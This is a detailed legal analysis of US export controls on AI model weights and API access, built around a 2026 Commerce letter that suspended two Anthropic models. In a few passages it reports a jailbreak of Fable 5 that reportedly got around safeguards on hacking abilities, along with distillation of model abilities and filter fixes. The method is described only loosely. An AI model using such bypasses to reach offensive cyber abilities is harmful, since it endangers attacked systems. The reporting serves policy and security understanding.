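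BIS leaves object code out of the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with time and effort, work backwards from it to something like the source code. By analogy, it would be odd to treat a customer who receives no part of the program more strictly than a foreign engineer who receives all of it in object code. But the analogy works only inside the United States, because sending object code to another country is an export. For a customer in Paris, the provider has to rely on the simpler point that the program never leaves its servers.

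BIS also addressed API access in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, includes the conditions for foreign data centres that wanted easier access to American chips. Under these conditions, providing API access to models was "not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. BIS evidently assumed, 17 months before the letter, that American companies could serve foreign customers from American servers, although the provision applied only to approved data centres and is no longer in force.

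In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein says the House thought it necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of US software delivered over the internet. Mayer Brown likewise reads the bill as a judgement that BIS needs more authority. The argument from the bill is the weakest of those against coverage, because one chamber's vote in 2026 does not show a court what Congress meant in 2018, and members may have wanted to confirm a power they thought BIS already had.

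Commerce might instead borrow from sanctions law, which Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services. According to the Harvard Law Review, this probably would not work, because Treasury's power covers "transactions", while BIS has to show an export or a release under a different statute.

API access on its own is therefore unlikely to be an export under the present rules. The two main arguments for coverage are that the model's abilities cross the border and that particular replies do.

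### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A rival laboratory can send a model a large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the replies. The rival never obtains the original weights, but its own model may be able to do many of the same things. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way.

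Commerce could argue that a customer who can distil a model has in effect received its technology, so giving the customer access is a release. The argument is reasonable as a description of the security problem, because keeping weights on a guarded server is less useful if a competitor can copy much of what the model does through ordinary customer access.

Treating access to a model as an export because the customer could distil it is a weak reading of the EAR. A customer who has not distilled the model has only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Similarly, sharing object code does not become a controlled release just because someone might reconstruct the source code. Even when a rival does distil a model, it trains new weights on its own computers, and these may behave like the original without revealing the original's weights or design.

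Even if a court accepted the theory, it would not cover most customers. Someone who asks a model to check a few contracts each week cannot train a competing model on the replies. The theory would best support a control on bulk querying by particular companies, which the provider might be able to enforce by checking accounts with unusual traffic. It gives little support to a ban on access by every foreign person.

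### Replies as controlled technology

Rozenshtein's theory begins with the possibility that a model's reply is an export. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gives a customer in another country the information needed to build such a tool, the reply may itself be technology that the provider has sent abroad.

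This avoids the main objection to treating access as a release, because the customer does receive the reply. It also fits the advisory opinions, in which BIS assumed that remote users were not receiving controlled technology. A company that e-mailed the same instructions to the same customer would be exporting them, and it is hard to see why the law should treat them differently because a model wrote them.

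The theory is therefore strong for some single replies, but Commerce would have to name the controlled item and show that the information in the reply was necessary for developing or using it and was not already public. The test may be stricter than "necessary". Mayer Brown reads the EAR as using "required" where the statute has "necessary", and export lawyers generally understand "required" to mean only the information responsible for the feature that made the item controlled. General advice on computer networks would fail that test even if an attacker found it useful.

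A ban on the whole model is much harder to justify on that basis. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary or required. Replies that nobody has asked for do not exist yet, so a customer again has only potential access to them. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that the provider's filters do not reliably stop dangerous replies. In Anthropic's case, the two sides disagreed about whether the filters were reliable.

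Under the theory, a provider could also break the law through a single reply that no employee had seen, because BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. To comply, the provider would need to know what each foreign customer was asking and which of millions of replies contained controlled information. Mayer Brown warns that other companies could be affected if BIS extended the letter's reasoning, especially those selling tools that find software flaws. But the firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to address the models' offensive abilities rather than claim authority over AI models in general.

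### The one published control on weights

BIS has published a control on the weights of general-purpose frontier models only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and in this one the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for ability because counting operations is easier than measuring how dangerous a model is. The threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 reporting order. Open-weight models were exempt at any size.

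The threshold could also rise. A note to the entry excluded any model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If the best model anyone could download performed like a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled, even those above the original threshold. This avoided restricting American companies' weights when foreign users could download something equally good. It also meant that each strong open release, including a Chinese one, would narrow the control. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model was below the threshold.

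A developer needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. The text in AGORA contains two large exceptions:

- Companies from the United States or a listed ally could move weights to their own facilities in most countries without a licence, if the facilities met strict security standards. Server rooms could not have windows, for example, and the site needed either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
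- Permanent, regular employees of such companies did not need a deemed-export licence. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at a US laboratory could keep working with the weights, but a temporary contractor might not have been able to.

BIS had therefore already considered the problem Anthropic faced in June 2026, when the letter covered its foreign staff, and had chosen to exempt most such employees.

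The control extended to some weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer abroad trained a covered model in a data centre that used controlled American chips, the weights were subject to the EAR, and so were any later versions fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular purpose. BIS also told cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train such models was a warning sign, and that they should ask whether the customer planned to export the result.

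#### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had asked Commerce to withdraw it, arguing that it would drive other countries to cheap Chinese technology.

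The rule remained law for 18 months after this announcement, although Harvard Law Review and others date its rescission to the announcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that one version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete.

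GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the blanket non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company could have argued that it had relied on the press release, but that argument might have failed.

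Entry 4E091 therefore still existed when Commerce wrote to Anthropic a month later, but enforcing it again would not have had the same effect as the letter. The entry covered weights, so API customers would have kept their access, and most of Anthropic's foreign employees would have been exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule in the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091. BIS kept a few other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

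Since that date the control list has had no entry specifically for frontier model weights. The weights can still be technology subject to the EAR, but a developer generally needs a licence only because of who will receive them, what the recipient will do with them, or a letter from BIS. BIS could control weights again by writing a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests a faster option, 0Y521, a temporary category for sensitive items not yet on the list. With a published threshold, all developers would at least know which models the government was concerned about.

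### How the November rule reaches remote use

The November rule also shows how BIS can restrict remote use without claiming that remote use is an export. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. A chip is a physical good and clearly an item, so BIS attached its condition to the sale.

The licence requirement depends on whether the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large order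 among linked buildings.

The condition still applies after the chips are sold. Suppose a data centre in Chile buys 5,000 of them for local banks, and two years later rents half of them to a Chinese AI company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Chile that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

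BIS had used a milder version of this method in January 2026. Its rule in the Federal Register let exporters get licences to send certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer screened its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as bringing protections on remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments. It says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed, but not entirely overturned, its old position on cloud computing. Renting out a computer is still generally not an export, though a data centre may need a licence for its chips.

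BIS's decision to regulate remote use through chip sales is modest evidence against the claim that API access is already an export. BIS would have had less reason to use this indirect method if it were confident that it could regulate remote use directly. But it has not conceded that it lacks that authority. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements involving remote access by Chinese companies.

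The method applies only when a chip crosses a border, or changes hands or use abroad, so it does not appear to stop a data centre in Virginia from renting American chips to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS power over that transaction. The rule may also affect model providers that use data centres overseas. It covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, and a lawyer could ask whether a Chinese company that sends millions of questions to a model in Chile has indirect access to the chips. Companies can raise such questions with BIS until the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

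### Five cases

An Indian engineer on a work visa copies, tests and modifies the weights of an unreleased model at a laboratory in San Francisco. This is probably a deemed export to India, because the laboratory has revealed technology to a foreign person. The laboratory's best counter-argument is that weights are object code, which the deemed export rule excludes. If the engineer only sends prompts to the model through an internal chat window, the engineer looks more like an ordinary customer, despite working for the developer.

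**A green-card holder does the same work.** There is no deemed export, because a lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person, even one with an Indian passport. This is easy to miss when a company or newspaper says an order covers "foreign nationals", which in everyday speech includes green-card holders. The exemption applies to release inside the United States. If the engineer takes the weights to Bangalore on a laptop, that is an export, as it would be for an American.

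Suppose a user in Paris pays for API access to a model. The weights stay in Virginia, and she receives only text. If she asks for a summary of a novel, the provider has probably exported nothing that the EAR cover. If the model gives her unpublished instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, that reply may be an export under Rozenshtein's theory, but her subscription would not necessarily be one. The government would have a better case for requiring the provider to block the dangerous reply than for requiring it to close her account.

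**A developer copies weights to a data centre abroad.** An American developer rents servers in Ireland to give European customers faster replies. Sending the weights there is an export even if the developer controls the servers, only its American staff can open the file, and no customer sees it. This is the clearest of the five cases because the item itself has left the country. A developer can avoid these questions by serving its European customers from the United States.

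Once a developer posts weights that anyone can download for free and pass on, the weights are published and no longer subject to the EAR. BIS cannot then require a licence for them by letter, because it can send such letters only for items subject to the EAR. The weights may not count as published if the developer gives the file only to approved applicants or forbids them to share it. If BIS sends a letter before the release, it could argue that uploading the file would export technology that is still secret, though the developer would reply that the upload also makes it public.

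For each case, the table also shows what is required now and what 4E091 would have required for a model above the threshold if BIS had enforced the entry.

| Case | Export or release? | Licence under 4E091 | Licence since 19 November 2026, without a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer at a US laboratory | Probably | No for a permanent employee of a US or listed allied company, otherwise yes | Generally no, unless a rule on uses or users applies |
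| Green-card holder at the same laboratory | No | No | No |
| Paying user in Paris | Probably not, apart from some replies | No, because the entry covered only weights | Generally no, but a reply containing listed technology could need one |
| Weights copied to a data centre abroad | Yes | Yes, unless a US or listed allied company used a secure site in a permitted country | Generally no, unless a rule on destinations, uses or users applies |
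| Weights posted for free download | Outside the EAR once published | No | No |

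## Ordering one company by letter: issue, compliance and lifting

Most of the developers in those five cases need no licence today, but BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on any one of them by sending it an is-informed letter, which takes effect without a published rule. The recipient has to decide within hours whether to obey, even if it doubts that BIS has read the law correctly. In June 2026 Anthropic had good arguments that API access is not an export, but it switched off both models anyway and negotiated their return less than three weeks later.

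### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence because of an item's user or purpose. Under most of its sections on weapons and military use, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is going to a forbidden use. BIS may also inform an exporter that it needs a licence because the risk of such a use is too high, regardless of what the exporter knows. Separate sections cover nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, ordinary military use, military intelligence and supercomputers.

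Commerce used section 744.22, which covers military intelligence, against Anthropic. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows BIS to give notice individually to a company, by amending the EAR, or by a separate notice in the Federal Register. Only individual notice is private. It must concern "specific" exports, reexports or transfers, and BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that the items will end up with military intelligence in a listed country. The section does not require BIS to show its evidence, set an end date or hear the company first.

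Several neighbouring sections, including those on nuclear weapons and missiles, allow only a particular senior BIS official, or someone acting at that official's direction, to give individual notice. A signed notice must follow any oral notice within two working days. Section 744.22 does not specify a signatory or require the notice to be in writing. Lutnick, the head of the department, signed the letter to Anthropic himself, which the section does not prohibit.

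The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the notice. To continue the transactions lawfully, the company must apply for a licence and disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. Imposing the requirement takes fewer officials than granting a licence, because the State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications but do not have to approve the letter that imposes the requirement.

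BIS could instead publish a new control-list entry or use the temporary 0Y521 series, where Y stands for a letter that marks the item as a commodity, software or technology. BIS used this series in January 2020 to control some satellite-imagery software. Exporters needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada, and any developer could read the technical description and check whether its software matched.

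| | Letter to one company | Ordinary control-list entry | Temporary 0Y521 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | The recipient | Every exporter of the item | Every exporter of the item |
| **Who can read it** | The recipient, unless someone publishes it | Anyone | Anyone |
| **When it binds** | On receipt | On the date in the published rule | On the date in the published rule |
| **What BIS must describe** | The transactions that need a licence | The item's technical features | The item's technical features |
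| **How long it lasts** | Until BIS withdraws it | Until BIS amends the list | One year, with possible extensions |

Secrecy can be useful when a model's safeguards have a flaw, because attackers might use a published rule to find it. A letter is less suitable when several companies sell products with similar abilities, because buyers can move to a competitor, and competitors cannot tell whether their own products would need a licence.

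### The Nvidia letters

BIS has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security. The best-known letters went to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models.

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 chips, and the forthcoming H100, to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a filing to investors, which said that the government wanted to address the risk of military use and that the requirement could cost Nvidia up to $400 million in sales that quarter. Within a week the government had authorised exports that Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100. On 7 October, about six weeks after the notice to Nvidia, BIS announced a rule that controlled chips of this class for every seller.

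In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it also needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in supercomputers. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the published limits. The company said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

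These precedents support Commerce's power to act by letter, but they offer much less support for the letter to Anthropic. Nvidia was selling physical goods, knew where each shipment was going, and needed a licence only for countries that worried the government. It could comply by holding back those orders while still selling to everyone else. The H20 case is a closer parallel in one respect, because Nvidia had followed the published rules and then had to bargain over a private one.

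### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 had been public for two days when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the jailbreak during a White House call about another matter, and that officials there sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

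On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". According to the source, the government did not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Accounts differ on what the 90 minutes were for. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. The more detailed Axios timeline puts the deadline before the export controls, as do Herrera and Nolan. If they are right, the deadline passed almost three hours before the letter came, while Anthropic was still free to refuse. The government could argue that the call counted as notice under section 744.22, but only if the caller told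 Anthropic that it needed a licence. The company's source did not mention a licence.

At President Trump's direction, Lutnick also phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that the letter was coming. After it arrived, Amodei realised that obeying it would mean taking the models offline, so he called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

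#### What Lutnick ordered

In a letter quoted by News Times, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied "until further notice". He did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's findings, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

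The order was broader than the ban on access by foreign nationals that Anthropic described in its public summary. If access is an export, Anthropic would also have needed a licence to serve an American working in Paris, because Paris is a "destination worldwide". Only US persons in the United States could then have kept access without a licence.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at Commerce, read the order much more narrowly. He called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", because it restricted exports of the models and a chatbot user does not receive the model. On that reading, Anthropic would have had to keep the weights in the country and away from foreign staff but could have left its service running.

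#### The military-intelligence ground

Section 744.22 covers military intelligence users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in a few countries under tighter US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. These users are the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Lutnick wrote that Fable and Mythos might reach such users, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

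Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

Commerce's best reply is that the section also covers "diversion". A customer in Toronto could pass a login or the model's answers to the GRU, and the section does not require the export itself to go to a listed country. An account is also much easier to share than a shipment of chips. But BIS may require a licence only for "specific" exports, and a requirement that covers every foreign person does not single out any. If the mere possibility of diversion were enough, BIS could restrict any useful product everywhere, and the list of countries would have no purpose. The risk of diversion could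 justify strict controls on Chinese and Russian customers and on resellers who do not know their users, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a British bank or an engineer whom Anthropic supervises in its own office.

#### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which is part of ECRA. The provision requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Because this power is not limited to listed countries, it fits a worldwide requirement better than section 744.22.

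The power applies, however, only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. That process must include a period for public comment, and officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would slow its spread. The government could not complete this process within three days of a model's release. BIS did not identify frontier models in its November 2018 request for comments, which Commerce could cite because it listed artificial intelligence among possible emerging technologies. BIS was then asking how to identify such technologies.

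Section 4817 contains a further limit that bears on the customer lawsuit against the letter. It forbids the Secretary to use the section's controls on technology covered by the exceptions in IEEPA. One of those exceptions is the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials but does not apply to ECRA as a whole. If Fable or its outputs are informational materials, section 4817 cannot support the letter, and Commerce would have to rely on the military intelligence ground alone.

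An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before. That is probably true of an interim control on a single company, but BIS had already published ordinary rules under the same section, including one on chip-design software in 2022.

#### Kessler's testimony

In July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. When a member asked about Jassy's warning, Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that CAISI, Commerce's testing centre for AI models, carries out such assessments.

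Kessler is right about section 744.22, which does not require other departments to approve a letter. His answer does not work for section 4817, because Commerce can use that power only after an interagency process has identified the technology. To defend both grounds, Commerce has to show that such a process took place earlier.

His point about the evaluation may have more to it than the timing suggests. Officials had only about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter to test the jailbreak. But government testers had worked on Fable before its release. The NSA had also been pressing for emergency export controls before then, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government may therefore have studied the model's general abilities for weeks and the flaw for only a few hours.

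### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The day after the letter, David Sacks gave the administration's side on X. By his account, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks wrote that the administration imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it would lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He denied that the controls were connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

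Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

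Both accounts of the sequence of events can be true. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the outside evidence on that favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though most had presumably not seen the report.

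Some evidence also supports the other side. Spencer Fane says Amazon's researchers got code demonstrating an exploit as well as a list of flaws, which sounds more serious than Anthropic's description. A US official quoted by Axios said CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that the changes it later proposed weren't good enough. Government specialists evidently thought there was something to fix, even if other models had the same weakness.

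Officials may also have had reasons that neither account covers. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, which would explain the reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that were to receive Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

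### What the recipient can do

A company that receives such a letter should first verify that it is real, because a competitor could forge one to shut down the company's product. The company can call BIS on a number from the bureau's website, ask which official authorised the letter, and record when it arrived. Lutnick had warned Amodei by telephone, so Anthropic had little reason to doubt its letter.

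The company then has to work out what the letter covers: which versions of the model, which people and places, whether its own staff are included, and whether any licence exception applies. The operative sentence of Lutnick's letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the version of Mythos that Anthropic had shared with selected companies in April. Elsewhere the letter names Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests he meant only the new ones. A company can ask BIS to clarify such points, but it must still comply with the letter while it waits.

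Anthropic had several ways to respond, and none of them would have fully satisfied the order while keeping normal service.

**Blocking foreign countries** is the quickest option. A provider can refuse connections from foreign internet addresses within minutes, and Anthropic already prohibited use from inside China. But users can disguise their location, and the block does not affect a German researcher in Boston who connects from an American address.

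**Verifying citizenship** would have preserved service for many Americans. Anthropic would have had to check each user's passport, green card or similar document and confirm that the user was in the United States. This is harder with business customers, because when a company builds a model into its own software, the provider sees the company's account and not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that requests may also come from internal tools and autonomous agents. Each business would have had to check its own staff and contractors, which could take weeks.

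**Removing foreign staff** is necessary whatever happens to customers, because staff may work with the weights themselves. The company has to identify them by immigration status rather than accent or birthplace. US law forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens and most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. These are broadly the people the EAR do not treat as foreign.

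Applying for a licence was not a realistic way to restore the service. BIS would have started from a presumption of denial, and the application form calls for details of military-intelligence users, which Anthropic would not have had for ordinary customers. A 1995 executive order also gives the government up to 90 days to decide. An individual licence suits a shipment of machines to a factory much better than a service with hundreds of millions of users.

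Keeping the service running and treating the letter as a control on weights was legally defensible, as Phillips-Robins's reading shows, but very risky given the penalties under ECRA. Lutnick had told Amodei that he wanted the models offline, so the company could hardly have said it misunderstood him.

Anthropic instead shut off access for everyone. It said it could not check nationality in real time, which is convincing for Fable 5, which was open to the public, but less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic meant to offer only to invited organisations. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic could have asked each of them to certify that only US persons in the United States would use the model. But checking 200 large employers would have taken more than one night, and the company's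 lawyers would have had to trust every answer.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued soon afterwards that officials had wanted to block the models for Americans too, and had used export controls knowing that the company could comply only by shutting the models down completely. Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei supports this, and it comes from a US official with no obvious reason to invent it. If the account is accurate, Commerce used its power over foreign access to block domestic access, which the statute does not allow it to do directly.

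#### Steps for customers

The letter bound Anthropic, not its customers, but section 4819 of title 50 makes it unlawful to cause or aid a violation, so a business that knowingly passed a controlled model on to foreign users could also be at risk. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to look for every tool that calls the model, including automatic updates that switch to the newest version and fallback settings that use the controlled model when another fails. It also advises them to disable or reroute those tools, find out which foreign staff had access, and keep records of when that access ended.

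Many customers' contracts probably did not cover the loss. Spencer Fane notes that service agreements usually cover short outages and long-term failure, but an 18-day government suspension falls between the two. The firm recommends contract terms on who pays, when the customer may leave, and how quickly the provider must offer another model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout the suspension.

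### Partial and full lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online over the weekend and in person at Commerce on 15 June. By the next day the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. They resumed, and co-founder Tom Brown took a larger part while Amodei stepped back. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction. CAISI and the NSA asked for more fixes, and the heads of several agencies approved the changes one after another.

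On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Brown, and removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted, so Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but would still have needed a licence to work on Fable 5, whose safeguards the government wanted repaired.

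The annex also had a wider effect than the law required. Anthropic did not need permission to serve Americans at home, but it restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations. The annex listed exceptions for foreign employees, but in practice it determined who could use the model at all, including Americans. Anthropic accepted this, understandably, while it was negotiating for Fable's return.

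Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a third letter on 30 June. "A license is no longer required" for exports of either model, he wrote on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In return, Anthropic had made three commitments, set out by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and by Spencer Fane:

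- **Find and deal with security risks before others report them.** Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that checks requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".
- **Work with the government on standards and release procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models.** Anthropic promised access for testing before release, computing power for joint research, and work on a shared security standard for the industry.
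- **Tell the government about malicious activity.** Anthropic also agreed to share information about jailbreaks quickly and to take part in a government clearing house for software vulnerabilities.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The detailed terms are not public, and the letter did not define a breach or provide for a hearing. Anthropic would face no direct fine for breaking a commitment, but it could lose its foreign customers again. The arrangement gave Commerce influence over future models, which it could not have gained by reviewing a licence application for Fable and Mythos. Commerce also obtained early access to those future models, four weeks after the president had described such access as voluntary.

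Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with stricter filters. Anthropic warned that the filters would send some ordinary coding and debugging requests to the older Opus 4.8 model until the company could reduce false alarms. Axios reported on 3 July that it was still unclear when and how Anthropic would release its models to allied countries.

### How well the procedure worked

The letter was a fast way to stop access. Commerce acted about a day after Jassy's warning, and the models were offline within five hours of the letter's arrival. An ordinary rule would have taken much longer to prepare and might have revealed the flaw to attackers. Lutnick also narrowed the order after two weeks and withdrew it four days later without having to amend a regulation. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed, these were real advantages.

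The procedure also led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had publicly defended its original ones, and the government's specialists got it to go further than it first proposed. But the 99% figure refers to the technique in Amazon's report and does not show how well the filters resist a new one. The order also did not keep the targeted ability away from attackers, who could use other models. Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results, and both remained on sale. Meanwhile, security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own systems.

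The worst failure was that Lutnick did not tell Anthropic in the letter what it had to fix. He wrote about foreign military intelligence, while the talks were mostly about a jailbreak. Officials could have described the flaw in a confidential annex and stated what test the new safeguards had to pass. That would have kept the flaw secret and given the company a definite target. Four House members asked Commerce on 18 June for its criteria for lifting the order, which suggests that nobody outside the negotiations knew them.

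Commerce could have issued a narrower order just as quickly. It could have limited the licence requirement to the listed countries and to resellers, exempted Anthropic's staff from the first day, and had the order expire after two weeks unless officials renewed it with reasons. Anthropic might then have kept most customers connected while it worked on the safeguards. However, a narrower letter would not have taken Fable away from Americans, and Lutnick reportedly wanted the model offline for everyone.

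Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary route for new models. If officials ask another developer to delay a release, that developer will now consider that it could receive a letter, even if the officials do not mention one.

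## Asking developers to hold back a release

Ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a milder procedure. Developers would voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release and work out with officials who should get them first. OpenAI went through an improvised version with GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026, before the official one existed.

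### What Executive Order 14409 says

Some administration officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. Axios reported that the order was delayed for weeks because of infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be. Trump did not sign an earlier draft. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted that the draft set a review period of 90 days, which the final order cut to 30.

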